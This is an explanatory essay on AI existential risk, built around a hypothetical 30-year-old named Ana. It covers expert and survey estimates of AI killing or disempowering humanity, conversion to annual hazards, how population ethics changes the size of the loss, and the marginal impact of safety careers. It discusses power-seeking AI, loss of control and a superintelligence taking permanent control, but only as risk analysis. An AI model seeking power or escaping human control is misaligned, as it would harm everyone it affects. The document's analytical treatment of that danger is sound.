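The institute asked about a disaster of that size again in late spring 2026. Bloomberg considered the institute's surveys the best attempt available. According to Insider.gr's Greek summary, Bloomberg's answer to whether AI will kill everyone was "probably not", though it considered the odds worryingly high.

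### Estimates from individuals

In September 2026, after Anthropic researcher Jacob Coxon resigned in protest, several of the field's best-known people publicly estimated the chance that AI kills everyone. Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment research at Anthropic, put it at more than 10% within a decade. *Will AI kill us all—or just make mathematicians obsolete?* (2026) reports his estimate and two others. Geoffrey Irving, formerly of OpenAI and Google DeepMind, said about 50% without giving a date, and Marcus Williams of OpenAI reportedly said 70% within three years if there is no regulation or coordinated slowdown.

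Other people's estimates are both higher and lower. In Axios' *Here's how AI could kill us all*, Roman Yampolskiy gives 99.99%, Elon Musk gives around 20%, and Yann LeCun declines to give a number but calls doom much less likely than a nuclear holocaust.

Geoffrey Hinton, who won a Nobel Prize for work on neural networks, has put the risk at 10% to 20%. He also told CNN that anybody who gives such probabilities is "really just making a wild guess". In September 2026 he told the BBC that nobody knows how to estimate the risk, but that 10% within a decade seemed "not unreasonable", according to IBTimes Australia's *Five Leading AI Experts Warn Superintelligence Could Kill Humans*. These views are consistent, because a guess may be the best anyone can do, and someone who refuses to guess still has to decide whether to take precautions.

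Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* similarly says that inside a laboratory "10%" can be shorthand for enormous uncertainty. Shendruk (2026), in *Stop trusting the extinction math*, objects that the number still sounds scientific and lends authority to a claim with no data behind it. She is right that Hubinger's 10% isn't a measurement, so Ana shouldn't treat it like one of her company's fire rates, but the lack of data is just as much a reason to doubt a confident 0.1%.

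### Why the numbers are so far apart

Some of the disagreement arises because people are answering different questions. Hubinger's figure is for the death of every human. The AI Impacts question also includes permanent disempowerment, which people might survive. Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, gave 25% to things going "really, really badly", which could cover much more. Newspapers often drop these distinctions. Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* cites headlines about the 2023 survey that reported a 5% chance that AI could wipe out humanity.

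The main AI Impacts question and Irving's 50% also have no deadline. Shendruk at one point changes Hubinger's "within the next decade" to "by 2030", which shortens the period from ten years to about four.

Forecasts also depend on unstated assumptions. Williams assumes that nobody regulates AI or slows it down. A commenter on Hanania's article points out that some low forecasts probably assume that governments will step in. Two people could therefore agree about how dangerous the technology is and still give very different forecasts.

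Even careful organisations can misreport their own survey results. The Forecasting Research Institute asked its expert panel to predict what share of the panel would later say that AI progress had been rapid. The average answer was 23%. The institute first presented this as the probability of rapid progress, then corrected it after a reader complained, according to comments on its *Introducing LEAP*.

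Estimates also depend on who answers. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) describes a survey of the audience at a Harvard event on AI risk, with a question adapted from AI Impacts. The median answer before the event was between 40% and 60%, compared with 5% among AI researchers in 2023. The Harvard question differed slightly and was asked more than two years later, but people who choose to attend an event about extinction are also likely to be unusually worried about it. The same is likely true of laboratory employees who speak out. Palisade Research, a nonprofit that published interviews with twelve of them, found them through its own contacts and admits that they aren't representative, as SMARTmania reports in *Šance na vyhynutí lidstva existuje, tvrdí bývalý výzkumník velkých AI laboratoří*.

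Different definitions and dates explain only part of the spread in estimates. Yampolskiy and LeCun would still disagree if they used the same definition and the same date.

### Three ways to settle on a number

Ana could defer to an average, since she isn't an AI researcher and the errors of many people partly cancel out. But her answer would depend mostly on whose average she chose. The superforecasters' median for extinction is 0.38%, while the Harvard audience's median for a somewhat broader outcome is around 50%. Errors also cancel only if people make them independently, and many experts have read the same books and polls. Asking a chatbot won't give her an independent opinion either. In *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%*, Kauk (2026) put the AI Impacts question to 241 language models. He thinks the 10% in his title probably reflects the models'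 training data, which includes the published surveys.

She could instead judge the argument herself by filling in Carlsmith's table. Then she would know which assumptions her number depends on and which news should change it. For example, a convincing method for reading an AI system's goals would lower her probability for premise 3. But small changes in her inputs move the answer from under 2% to over 12%, and she has no track record for judging how good those inputs are.

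The third way is to use a range of probabilities and check whether each decision stays the same across it. If she would make the same choice at 1% and at 50%, she needn't settle which is right. If her choice changes somewhere in between, the disagreement that matters to her is whether the probability is above or below that point. A reader argues in another comment under Hanania's article that a 2% and a 17% chance of extinction call for very similar government policies. That seems plausible for governments, but it may not hold for someone deciding how much of her salary to lock away until she is 65.

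Ana can use a wide enough range to justify almost any decision, because some number in it will support what she already wanted to do. A range is still the best of the three methods for her, provided she fixes the numbers before working out what they imply for her decision. The other two methods can help her choose those numbers.

### Turning a total into a yearly chance

A probability is of little use for planning without a time span. The easiest way to compare estimates with different spans is to convert each into an annual hazard, the chance that the catastrophe happens in a given year if it has not happened already.

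Call the annual hazard *h*, and suppose for now that it stays the same every year. The chance of getting through one year safely is 1 − *h*, so the chance of getting through *n* years is (1 − *h*)ⁿ. If *p* is the chance of a catastrophe at some point in those years, then (1 − *h*)ⁿ = 1 − *p*, which gives:

h = 1 − (1 − p)^(1/n)

A 10% chance over 20 years means a constant hazard of 1 − 0.9^(1/20), or about 0.53% a year. Dividing the probability by the number of years works well enough for small probabilities, but not for large ones. For a 50% chance over 20 years, division gives 2.5% a year, but the hazard is 3.4%, because each year's hazard applies only if the catastrophe hasn't already happened.

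The formula lets us compare the dated estimates. The last column gives the 20-year probability each one implies if its hazard stays constant from the year of the estimate.

| Estimate | As stated | Annual hazard | Over 20 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Superforecasters, 2022 | 0.38% by 2100 | 0.005% | 0.1% |
| AI specialists, 2022 | 3% by 2100 | 0.04% | 0.8% |
| Carlsmith, 2021 | 5% by 2070 | 0.10% | 2.1% |
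| Carlsmith, 2022 | over 10% by 2070 | over 0.22% | over 4.3% |
| Hubinger, 2026 | over 10% in 10 years | over 1.0% | over 19% |

Hubinger's figure implies almost five times the yearly risk that Carlsmith's later figure does, though the two sound the same. The actual gap is wider, because Hubinger counts only extinction, while Carlsmith counts any permanent loss of human power.

### When the danger might come

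The hazard probably won't be constant. AI can't take over before someone builds a system capable of it, so the hazard should be low at first and higher once such systems exist. It might fall again if people learn to make them safe. Williams must have something like this in mind, because a 70% chance over three years is a hazard of 33% a year, and if that continued for 20 years, survival would be almost impossible.

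Much therefore depends on when very advanced AI arrives. In the AI Impacts survey, the combined forecast gave a 50% chance that by 2042 machines could do every task better and more cheaply than people. That date was 2061 in the 2016 survey and 2047 in the 2023 one. But when AI Impacts asked when machines could take over every occupation, the date was 2098, more than half a century later. Occupations are made up of tasks, so the two answers are hard to reconcile, and the survey's designers can't fully explain the gap. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) lists such wording effects among the main weaknesses of expert surveys.

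A small poll from October 2026 suggests that many researchers now expect progress sooner. The news site Cybernews asked 103 researchers about artificial general intelligence, meaning a system that can do a wide range of intellectual tasks at least as well as a well-trained person. Playtech's *Cercetătorii avertizează asupra celui mai mare risc al AI* reports that 22% thought it already existed and another 24% expected it within two years. On superintelligence, 6% thought it already existed and 13% thought it might take more than 25 years.

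The timing of the risk can matter to Ana as much as the total. Suppose the chance of a catastrophe in the next 20 years is 10%. If dangerous systems are ten years away, she faces no risk until she is 40 and about 1% a year after that. If the danger is concentrated in the next five years, she faces about 2% a year until she is 35 and none afterwards. Her chance of reaching 50 without a catastrophe is 90% in both cases, but a holiday planned for when she is 33 is at risk only in the second.

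### The range Ana will use

Ana plans with probabilities of 1%, 10% and 50% over the next 20 years. She will be 50 at the end of that period, which includes 2042. She assumes a constant hazard because she has no good reason to prefer a particular pattern.

| Chance over 20 years | Annual hazard | Within 5 years | Within 10 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.05% | 0.25% | 0.5% |
| 10% | 0.53% | 2.6% | 5.1% |
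| 50% | 3.4% | 16% | 29% |

The low figure is close to what the specialists in the 2022 tournament implied, and matches the lowest quartile in the AI Impacts survey. The middle figure is the AI Impacts median, with a deadline that the survey didn't set. It lies between Carlsmith's later estimate and Hubinger's, though someone who trusts structured arguments more than the views of laboratory staff could defend 3% or 5% instead. The high figure is Irving's estimate of even odds, also with a date added. The estimates of LeCun and most superforecasters fall below this range, and Yampolskiy's falls above it.

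These three figures aren't equally likely, and Ana shouldn't average them. The average would be about 20%, and more than four fifths of it would come from the 50% figure.

In recent American life tables, a woman of 30 has roughly a 0.1% chance of dying within the year, and a man of 30 roughly 0.2%. Ana's low figure is therefore about half her ordinary risk of death this year, her middle figure about five times that risk, and her high figure more than thirty times. Her ordinary risk rises with age, so this one-year comparison understates it a little. Over the 20 years it is about 3%, so at the middle figure an AI catastrophe is about three times as likely as her dying of any other cause.

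Ana might survive a loss of control, so her chance of being killed by AI is lower than the table suggests, unless smaller AI disasters add enough risk to offset this. To plan her pension, she needs the probability that she won't live to draw it or that the money will be worthless. That probability is only part of the 1%, 10% or 50%.

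## Working out how much would be lost

About 8.3 billion people are alive in 2026, and extinction would kill all of them. Lowering its probability by one percentage point therefore saves 83 million lives in expectation (0.01 × 8.3 billion).

For comparison, Bostrom (2026) puts deaths from all ordinary causes at 170,000 a day in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*. At that rate, 83 million people die in about 16 months. He also assumes that the average person has about 40 years left, so 83 million deaths would mean about 3.3 billion years of life lost.

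*Three mistakes in the moral mathematics of existential risk* (Thorstad, 2023) cites the charity evaluator GiveWell's estimate that 5,000 dollars spent on bed nets could save a life from malaria. At that price, saving 83 million lives would cost 415 billion dollars. A programme that cut the risk of extinction by one percentage point for less than this would save lives more cheaply than bed nets, even if future generations counted for nothing. The comparison slightly favours the programme, because malaria mostly kills small children, who have more than 40 years to lose.

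Many writers on existential risk think that this way of counting leaves out nearly all of the loss.

### Astronomical waste

Bostrom (2003), in *Astronomical Waste*, began with the energy that stars pour into empty space, which an advanced civilisation could use to support people. He estimated how many lives humanity loses by not yet doing so:

1. The Virgo Supercluster, the group of galaxies that includes ours, has about 10¹³ stars.
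2. With technology that scientists have at least outlined, each star could power 10⁴² computer operations a second.
3. A human brain performs perhaps 10¹⁷ operations a second, so one star could run 10²⁵ simulated minds, and the supercluster 10³⁸.
4. If each mind lives for a century, every century of delay in settling the supercluster costs about 10³⁸ lives. That is roughly 10²⁹ lives a second.

For readers who doubt that people can be simulated, Bostrom assumed ten billion biological humans around each star, which still gives a loss of more than ten trillion lives a second.

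Bostrom concluded from this that reducing existential risk matters more than developing technology quickly. Suppose the usable future lasts a billion years. A delay of ten million years would lose 1% of it, the same expected loss as from raising the chance of an existential catastrophe by one percentage point. So someone who wants as many good lives as possible should accept a delay of up to ten million years to lower that chance by one percentage point. Galaxies last for billions of years, so Bostrom put the figure at "over 10 million". Any delay that people could really cause would last years or decades, so a total utilitarian should choose safety over speed whenever the two conflict.

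The huge numbers of stars and minds cancel out of this comparison, which depends only on how long the delay is relative to how long the future could be. A reader who thinks the figure of 10³⁸ is absurd can therefore still accept the conclusion.

The argument assumes that future lives would be worth living, and that a life doesn't count for less because many others are happy too, or for much less because it comes later. Bostrom thinks people who aren't utilitarians can accept all this. They might, for example, value friendship or noble character more than pleasure and still think that more of these is better.

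### The 10¹⁶ estimate

Ten years later, in the paper that revised his definition of existential risk, Bostrom made a similar argument that counted only people on Earth. He supposed that the population stays at one billion for another billion years. That makes 10¹⁸ years of life, or 10¹⁶ lives of a hundred years each.

One millionth of one percentage point is 0.000001 × 0.01, or 10⁻⁸. Cutting the risk by that much would save 10¹⁶ × 10⁻⁸ = 10⁸ (100 million) lives in expectation. If only the 8.3 billion people alive now count, the same cut would save 83 in expectation.

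Bostrom called his estimate conservative because it ignores space settlement and simulated minds. Whether to use 83, 100 million or a figure in between depends partly on whether it matters that future people come to exist.

### How the loss depends on who counts

On total utilitarianism, all 10¹⁶ lives count, provided that they are good ones.

Average utilitarianism is the view that an outcome is better the higher the average wellbeing of everyone who ever lives. Thorstad's paper includes a rough estimate that 100 billion people have lived so far. Suppose, with invented scores, that their lives average 50 points out of 100 and that later lives would average 60. If humanity ends now, the average stays near 50. If a trillion more people live, it rises to 59.1, and if ten thousand times as many live (10¹⁶), it rises to just under 60. If later lives averaged only 50, extinction would hardly change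 the average, except by cutting short the lives of people alive now, and if they averaged 40, extinction would raise it.

An average utilitarian has to ask how good future lives would be, and can mostly ignore how many there would be. Few philosophers hold this view. One problem is that it implies that adding a happy person is bad if she would be even slightly less happy than average.

Other philosophers, including Jan Narveson and Johann Frick, have argued that adding happy people makes the world neither better nor worse. On this view, a couple who decide not to have a child haven't deprived anyone, because the child never exists. If they are right, the 10¹⁶ lives drop out of the calculation and one percentage point is worth 83 million lives again.

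Most people who find this attractive don't think the same about misery. If the couple knew that their child would live in constant agony, that would be a strong reason not to have it. Philosophers call this pair of beliefs the Asymmetry, and Harris describes it in *Summary*. It seems to imply that it might be better for humanity to die out, because any long future will contain some miserable people and the happy ones can't make up for them. The philosopher Andreas Mogensen has argued that the Asymmetry doesn't support this conclusion, but anyone who accepts the Asymmetry needs some argument of that kind.

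Extinction is a much smaller loss under the Asymmetry than under total utilitarianism, but a permanent dictatorship in which billions of people lead miserable lives could be equally bad under both.

On a person-affecting view, extinction is bad because people lose their remaining years, and perhaps the point of projects they hoped others would continue. Bostrom wrote in 2003 that if each person loses about 40 years, the disaster is "in the same big ballpark" as poverty, hunger and disease. Preventing it would be very important, but wouldn't automatically come before everything else.

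The table uses 10¹⁶ future lives and the invented scores of 50 and 60.

| View | Loss from extinction | Gain from one percentage point less risk |
|---|---|---|
| Total utilitarianism | 10¹⁶ lives | 10¹⁴ lives |
| Average utilitarianism | 10 points of average wellbeing | 0.1 points |
| Adding happy people is neutral | 8.3 billion lives | 83 million lives |
| Person-affecting view | About 330 billion years of life | About 3.3 billion years of life |

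The last two rows describe the same loss in different units. People who use different units might still disagree about policy, because someone who cares about particular living people also has to consider what else could lengthen or shorten those people's lives.

### What people alive now could lose by waiting

If superintelligence went well, it might cure most diseases and reverse ageing. Delaying it would then mean that people die who could have lived for centuries. Bostrom wrote in 2003 that a person-affecting utilitarian would therefore have to balance the risk of dying of old age against the risk of a catastrophe that kills everyone. His 2026 paper tries to calculate that balance.

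He compares building superintelligence to risky surgery for a condition that will otherwise kill the patient. Without it, people alive now have an average of 40 years left. With it, he assumes that everyone would face the death rate of a healthy 20-year-old, about 0.07% a year, for as long as they live. That gives a life expectancy of about 1,400 years. Let *x* be the probability that superintelligence kills everyone. Launching it immediately gives people more expected years than never launching it if:

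(1 − x) × 1,400 > 40

This is true whenever *x* is below 97%. The result depends heavily on the figure of 1,400. If superintelligence added only 20 years to the average life, the highest acceptable risk would be one third.

"Now or never" is an unrealistic choice, because people could also wait while researchers make the technology safer. About one person in 40 dies each year in Bostrom's model, so waiting has a cost. These are some of the best delays in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, assuming that a year of life is worth the same whenever it comes:

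| Yearly fall in the risk | 5% risk at the start | 20% | 50% | 80% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% of its current level | None | None | None | 14.3 years |
| 10% | None | 8 months | 9.4 years | 13.8 years |
| 50% | 7 months | 2.6 years | 3.9 years | 4.6 years |

In the middle row, if the risk starts at 20% and falls by a tenth in a year, waiting a year makes the launch two percentage points safer. But 2.5% of people die during that year and lose an 80% chance of a very long life, which is also a loss of two points. The gain and the loss are about equal, so it is worth waiting only a few months. If the risk starts at 50%, waiting a year gains five points and loses just over one, so waiting makes sense for years, until the risk has fallen to about 19%.

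Most people would be horrified by a 19% chance of killing everyone, but it is acceptable in Bostrom's model because the model gives no weight to anyone not yet born. Reducing the risk by one percentage point is worth more than ten million years of delay on the total view, but only about half a year in Bostrom's model when the risk is 20%.

Bostrom tried several changes to the model. Discounting later years by 3% a year lengthens most of the longer delays, and so does assuming that an extra decade matters less to someone who expects to live for centuries. The delays still tend to be a few years unless the danger is great and safety work is slow. He expects safety research to go fastest once developers have the finished system to study, so he favours moving quickly until then and pausing briefly before releasing it.

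*A simple model of AGI deployment risk* (Binder, 2021) found that a risk of a few percent could be a rational gamble for humanity as a whole, and that people who care only about their own survival should accept a higher risk. In *Full speed ahead*, however, the mathematician Olle Häggström describes Bostrom's paper as an argument for accelerating AI, a position he finds "abhorrent" in present circumstances. He is 58 and fears that AI may kill him before he reaches 65.

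The comparison with surgery is weak because a patient chooses the operation for himself, while a few companies would be choosing this one for billions of people who don't all have the same interests. As Bostrom says, the old, the sick and the poor have more to gain from an early launch, while young and healthy people can afford to wait. Ana, at 30, probably has more than 40 years left, so the best date for her is later than the model's. Bostrom also concedes that if medicine were about to slow ageing drastically without superintelligence, it might make sense to wait 50 years. His case for speed therefore depends partly on how likely that is, which he doesn't estimate.

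He doesn't present this as a complete answer. *Optimal timing for superintelligence* leaves future generations for later work and recommends no particular policy. In a discussion of the paper on LessWrong, a reply that appears to be his adds that he wouldn't argue that the person-affecting stance is the correct one.

His calculation is an argument against long delays, but not for neglecting safety. If successful AI would give everyone 1,400 years of life, lowering the risk by one percentage point without any delay would give each living person 14 more years on average. If people have only 40 years to lose, the same reduction would give them less than five months. Assuming very long lives therefore makes safety research 35 times as valuable, even though it also makes haste more attractive.

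### Thorstad's simple model

Total utilitarians don't face this trade-off, and the case for prevention looked overwhelming for them. Thorstad argues in *High Risk, Low Reward* that it may not be, even if every future life counts in full. People who call prevention astronomically important often also think humanity faces very high risks, and he thinks these two beliefs are in tension.

He starts with a model due to Ord. Suppose that every century of human existence has the same value *v*, that each century carries the same risk *r* of extinction, and that nothing of value happens after extinction. As with the annual hazard, the chance of surviving *n* centuries is (1 − *r*)ⁿ. Adding up *v* times the chance of surviving each century gives the expected value of the future:

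V = v(1 − r) + v(1 − r)² + v(1 − r)³ + … = v(1 − r)/r

If the risk is 20% a century, the future is worth only four times as much as one century, but if the risk is 0.1%, the future is worth 999 times as much.

Now suppose that someone reduces this century's risk by a fraction *f*, and leaves later risks as they are. The chance of surviving the century rises by *f* × *r*. Survival is worth this century plus the expected future after it, which comes to *v* + *v*(1 − *r*)/*r*, or *v*/*r*. The gain is therefore:

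fr × v/r = fv

The size of the risk cancels out of the calculation. Halving a risk of 20% adds ten percentage points to the chance of survival, and survival is worth 5*v*, so the gain is 0.5*v*, or half the value of one century. Halving a risk of 2% adds one percentage point, but survival is worth 50*v*, so the gain is the same. Even removing all of this century's risk would gain no more than *v*.

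If we compare cuts of equal size in percentage points, which might seem fairer, pessimism makes prevention less valuable. A cut of 0.1 percentage points is worth 0.005*v* if the risk is 20%, and 0.5*v* if the risk is 0.2%.

A century of human life is still worth a great deal. If *v* is ten billion lives and the risk is 20%, Bostrom's reduction of one millionth of a percentage point would save about 500 lives. The same reduction would save 83 lives if only living people count, and 100 million by Bostrom's own figure. Harris concludes only that preventing extinction would be one of several important priorities.

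Thorstad then changes the model in ways that should favour prevention. Suppose each century is better than the last, with the second worth 2*v*, the third 3*v* and so on. If the risk is 20% a century, cutting this century's risk by 10% is then worth 0.5*v*. If the value of successive centuries grows with the square instead (*v*, 4*v*, 9*v*), the same cut is worth 4.5*v*. If the risk is only 0.2% a century, the cut is worth 50*v* under the first kind of growth and 49,950*v* under the second. So growth can make prevention astronomically valuable, but only if the risk is already low. Thorstad also considers an action that cuts the risk by 10% in every century forever. At 20% a century and without growth, that is worth just over 0.5*v*.

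Ana can put her range into the simple model by assuming that her risk for the next 20 years stays the same in every later 20-year period. A 1% risk over 20 years is then 4.9% over a century, and the future is worth about 19*v*. A 10% risk becomes 41% over a century, and the future is worth 1.4*v*. A 50% risk becomes 97%, and the future loses nearly all its value.

That last result suggests what is wrong with applying the model to AI. Hardly anyone who puts the risk at 50% expects humanity to face that risk again every 20 years. They think humanity will either lose control of superintelligence or learn to live with it.

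### Whether the danger will pass

The astronomer Carl Sagan suggested that civilisations go through a dangerous period after inventing powerful technology, and that those that survive it become fairly safe. Thorstad calls this the time of perils hypothesis. If it is true, humanity could have an extremely long future if it survives this century, and preventing an existential catastrophe could be astronomically valuable even though the risk is high now.

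In his version of the model, the risk stays at 20% a century for some number of centuries, then falls permanently to a lower level. The table shows the value of cutting this century's risk by a tenth.

| Later risk per century | Danger lasts 2 centuries | 10 centuries | 50 centuries |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 1.6v | 0.4v | 0.1v |
| 0.1% | 16v | 2.8v | 0.1v |
| 0.01% | 160v | 26.9v | 0.1v |

How much would be lost depends on both how long the danger lasts and how high the risk is afterwards. Thorstad compares two people who each have a 20% chance of dying every day, one for a weekend and the other for a year. The first should do a lot to survive, because she may have a long life afterwards. The second will almost certainly die whatever she does, so it makes more sense for her to enjoy the time she has.

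He doubts that anyone has given good reasons to expect a short danger followed by a very low risk. He considers three.

Sagan and Ord hope that humanity will become wiser. Thorstad objects that they don't explain what this would involve or how it would reduce the risk by so much. He considers greater unity between nations as an example. Some countries already have at least 5% of the world's population, so a united world would have at most twenty times as many people to protect as one of those countries does now. By his reckoning, preventing extinction would therefore be at most twenty times as important to a united world, which is a much smaller change than the hypothesis requires.

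Leopold Aschenbrenner uses an economic model to argue that as people grow richer, they care less about buying more things and more about staying alive, so they spend more on safety. Thorstad thinks this is among the best arguments for the hypothesis. But in the model the danger comes from consumption, while the dangers that worry people most come from new technology. The result also assumes that societies spend optimally, but each country would rather let others pay for safety, and elections reward quick results.

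Settling other planets would protect humanity from asteroids and volcanoes. But Ord estimates the total existential risk from natural causes this century at about 1 in 10,000, compared with 1 in 6 for all existential risks. Thorstad finds it hard to imagine a superintelligence taking control of the Earth and then losing to a few colonists on Mars.

These are good objections. But in a footnote he sets aside the argument that matters most here, that AI itself could end the dangerous period by putting a single system in charge that can manage the other risks. He says the questions it raises are too difficult for one paper.

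### Three mistakes in the arithmetic

In *Three mistakes*, Thorstad looks at how longtermists, who give great weight to effects on the far future, arrive at their estimates. He mostly sets aside the time of perils hypothesis and again accepts that all future lives count.

**Treating risk over all time as this century's risk.** Bostrom's 10¹⁶ lives require humanity to survive for ten million centuries. For the chance of that to reach even 10⁻⁸, the risk in every century must be below about two in a million, around a hundred thousand times lower than the 15% to 20% that many longtermists give for this century. So the change that Bostrom describes as a millionth of a percentage point requires an enormous reduction in the risk per century. People alive today may be able to lower the risk in their own century, but they have little influence over the risk a million years from now.

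Thorstad argues that estimates of the value of preventing one catastrophe are too high when they ignore other dangers. His example is an estimate by Piers Millett and Andrew Snyder-Beattie, who imagined spending 250 billion dollars to cut the risk from engineered pandemics by 1%. In the most favourable of their three models, each year of life saved costs between 13 cents and 5 dollars. But people saved from a pandemic could still die in a nuclear war or an AI catastrophe. If the total risk is 20% a century, the cost rises to between 50 and 200 dollars. If the spending lowers the risk only in the present century, the cost is between 250 and 1,000 dollars. Thorstad's benchmark for the best global health charities is about 100 dollars. Estimates for work on AI have the same problem, because a world that survives AI may still be destroyed by a pathogen.

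Longtermists often multiply the number of people the Earth could hold by the number of centuries it will stay habitable, which assumes that the population stays large. But women now have about 2.3 children on average, down from more than five in 1965, and in many countries the figure is already too low to maintain the population. The economists Mike Geruso and Dean Spears calculated that if the world average settled at 1.66, only 20 to 30 billion more people would ever be born, even without a catastrophe.

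If Geruso and Spears are right, the dispute about population ethics loses most of its importance. With 30 billion future people and 8.3 billion living ones, extinction would be less than five times as bad if everyone counts as it would be if only the living count. On Bostrom's numbers, it would be more than a million times as bad.

Some people expect groups that have many children to become a larger share of the population, or technology to make raising children easier. Thorstad replies that birth rates are falling in those groups too, and that washing machines and disposable nappies didn't stop birth rates from falling. He leaves out digital minds, whose numbers wouldn't depend on birth rates.

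Even settling the galaxy might not bring the estimated loss back up to the astronomical figures. The philosopher Christian Tarsney modelled humanity spreading in all directions at a tenth of the speed of light. He found that a million dollars spent on preventing extinction does more good than the same sum spent on global health only if the risk of extinction is below about 1.3% a century. Thorstad adds the assumption that settlers stay on each new planet for a thousand years before their descendants move on, which lowers that threshold to about 0.15%.

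### The critics' answers

*Extinction risk and longtermism*, a reply to Thorstad on a forum for effective altruists, raises several objections. The most important for AI rests on the difference between state risks and transition risks. Nuclear war is a state risk, since humanity is exposed to it for as long as the weapons exist. Superintelligence may be a transition risk, which humanity faces once and either survives or doesn't. If so, a model that applies the same risk in every century counts a one-time risk repeatedly. It is also possible that nobody can build superintelligence, in which case it poses no risk.

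This seems right, but surviving AI isn't enough by itself. The other dangers have to fall too, or the 20% risk per century that Thorstad's opponents worry about might drop to 10% and stay there. The critic replies that a benign superintelligence with a permanent advantage over its rivals might neutralise those dangers, and that there is perhaps a 5% or 10% chance that this or something else will make humanity safe for good.

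A small chance of lasting safety makes a large difference. Suppose the risk this century is 20%, and that if humanity survives there is a 10% chance that the risk falls permanently to 0.1% a century and a 90% chance that it stays at 20%. Cutting this century's risk by a tenth is then worth about 2*v*, roughly twenty times its value in the simple model. With a 0.5% chance of lasting safety, it would be worth only 0.2*v*. When a reader asked where the 5% came from, the critic called it a subjective judgement but felt confident that 0.5% was too low.

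It is hard to say who is right about this number. One reason for caution is that a single system powerful enough to suppress every other danger forever could also impose the permanent tyranny that Greaves described.

Another objection is that one pessimistic estimate of the yearly extinction risk shouldn't decide the matter, because the futures in which the risk turns out to be low contain most of the expected value. The economist Nicholas Stern's review of climate change used a risk of 0.1% a year. Another economist, Yew-Kwang Ng, thought this at least ten times too high. Suppose each is equally likely to be right, and take Ng's figure as 0.01%. The chance of surviving 5,000 years is then 0.7% if Stern is right and 61% if Ng is, or about 31% overall. Simply averaging the two yearly risks would give 6%.

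This is a good reason to distrust any single value of *r*, though it doesn't refute the simple model. In that model, a 10% cut in this century's risk is worth 0.1*v* whatever *r* is. Uncertainty about *r* matters more if the work removes a fixed number of percentage points, or if the risk may fall later.

The same reasoning applies to population. Even if birth rates will probably keep falling, a 1% chance of 10¹⁶ future lives adds 10¹⁴ to the expected total, thousands of times more than Geruso and Spears's whole projection. Someone who always follows expected value will therefore reach astronomical numbers again. Thorstad mentions philosophers who reject this step because they think tiny chances of vast gains shouldn't dominate every decision. A 1% chance isn't tiny, but nobody has a good way to tell whether the right figure is 1% or one in a billion.

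### The loss Ana will plan with

Ana can begin with 83 million lives for each percentage point of extinction risk and treat future generations as a multiplier, without settling population ethics or predicting the next billion years. The multiplier is less than five on Geruso and Spears's projection and more than a million on Bostrom's. If counting only the living is enough to justify a decision to reduce the risk, the multiplier can't change that decision unless she thinks the future would be bad. If the decision depends on a multiplier of a million, it depends on some of the least certain numbers in the argument.

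The figure of 83 million applies only to extinction, while her planning range also includes a permanent loss of control that people might survive. At her middle figure of 10%, if extinction accounts for half of the probability, the expected loss among people now alive is 0.05 × 8.3 billion, or 415 million lives. If the other half happened and the loss of control were slow and comfortable, people now alive might lose very little, but later generations could still lose most of what they might have had.

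## Estimating what one person's effort changes

Cutting the risk of extinction by one percentage point would save 83 million lives in expectation, but Ana can take credit for some of them only if something she does changes the risk. *Risks from power-seeking AI systems*, a guide by the career-advice nonprofit 80,000 Hours, compares a 1% risk from AI to a plane with a one-in-a-hundred chance of crashing. Any passenger would want people working to make that plane safer. But a passenger who knows nothing about engines wouldn't make it safer by trying to help, however much she has at stake.

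Ana needs to know her marginal effect, which is the difference that one more person, hour or dollar makes given what others already do. Suppose that 10,000 people work on the risk over the next 20 years and together cut the chance of extinction by one percentage point. Each worker cuts it by an average of 0.01 ÷ 10,000, or one in a million. Multiplying that by the world's 8.3 billion people gives 8,300 expected lives saved per career, not counting future generations. Every input except the world's population is a guess, and Ana's marginal effect may differ from the average.

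### What the whole field could achieve

Nobody has measured how much safety work lowers the risk. One way to guess is to sort possible futures into three groups. In the first, AI turns out to be safe with little effort. In the second, a catastrophe happens whatever researchers do, perhaps because their methods fail or because companies ignore them. Safety work can change the outcome only in the third. If the risk is 10%, Ana's middle figure, lowering it by one percentage point means preventing one in ten of the catastrophes that would otherwise happen. If the risk is 1%, it means preventing all of them, and if the risk is 50%, one in fifty.

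It may therefore be better to guess what share of the risk the field removes than how many percentage points. If the field prevents a tenth of catastrophes whatever the level of risk, and every catastrophe would be an extinction, the average worker saves 830 lives at Ana's low figure, 8,300 at the middle one and 41,500 at the high one. But the share probably falls as the risk rises. People who put the risk at 50% often do so because they think the technical problem is very hard, which is also a reason to expect each person working on it to achieve less.

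In the 2023 survey by Grace and colleagues, most respondents called alignment, the problem of getting AI systems to do what people intend, harder or much harder than other problems in AI. Some researchers think it is virtually impossible to reduce the risk without stopping AI development altogether. 80,000 Hours is more optimistic, partly because developers can combine several imperfect safeguards. If three safeguards each miss one dangerous system in five and fail independently, all three will miss only one in 125, but the second and third add nothing if the same trick defeats all of them.

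80,000 Hours also argues that more people should work on the problem even if success is unlikely, since doing nothing could be better only if the problem were extremely hard to solve. That is persuasive for humanity as a whole, but Ana has more options than working on AI or doing nothing. She could also pay to protect children from malaria.

### How many people already work on it

80,000 Hours estimated that about 300 people were working on catastrophic risks from AI in 2022. A 2025 analysis counted 1,100 but probably missed many, since it covered only organisations that describe their work as AI safety. 80,000 Hours now estimates "a few thousand", though some of them work on dangers other than power-seeking AI. The Nature Conservancy, a single environmental charity, employs 3,000 to 4,000 people.

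Few of these people work at the companies building the most advanced systems. Parmy Olson's March 2026 column in Mint, *Do AI companies care about safety as much as they claim to?*, reports a count by Glass.ai, a business intelligence firm that searched LinkedIn profiles, company websites and news articles. Glass.ai found 373 full-time safety staff among more than 11,000 employees at OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Anthropic and xAI, or about 3%. The first three companies called the figure too low but wouldn't give their own. But the count also included people who try to stop chatbots from harming users' mental health, work that has little to do with extinction.

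The field is still growing. LinkedIn said in October 2026 that hiring demand for AI safety jobs had risen 91% in a year, according to the Korean newspaper Segye Ilbo (*성능 경쟁 커질수록 통제도 과제…‘AI 안전’ 인력 찾는 기업들*). LinkedIn's category is broad, though, and includes building safety features into ordinary products.

The 10,000 in Ana's calculation is therefore a guess about the field's typical size over 20 years, a few times its current size. If 3,000 people could achieve the same one percentage point, each would save nearly 28,000 expected lives. They would probably achieve less than 10,000 people would, but perhaps not 70% less.

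### Diminishing returns

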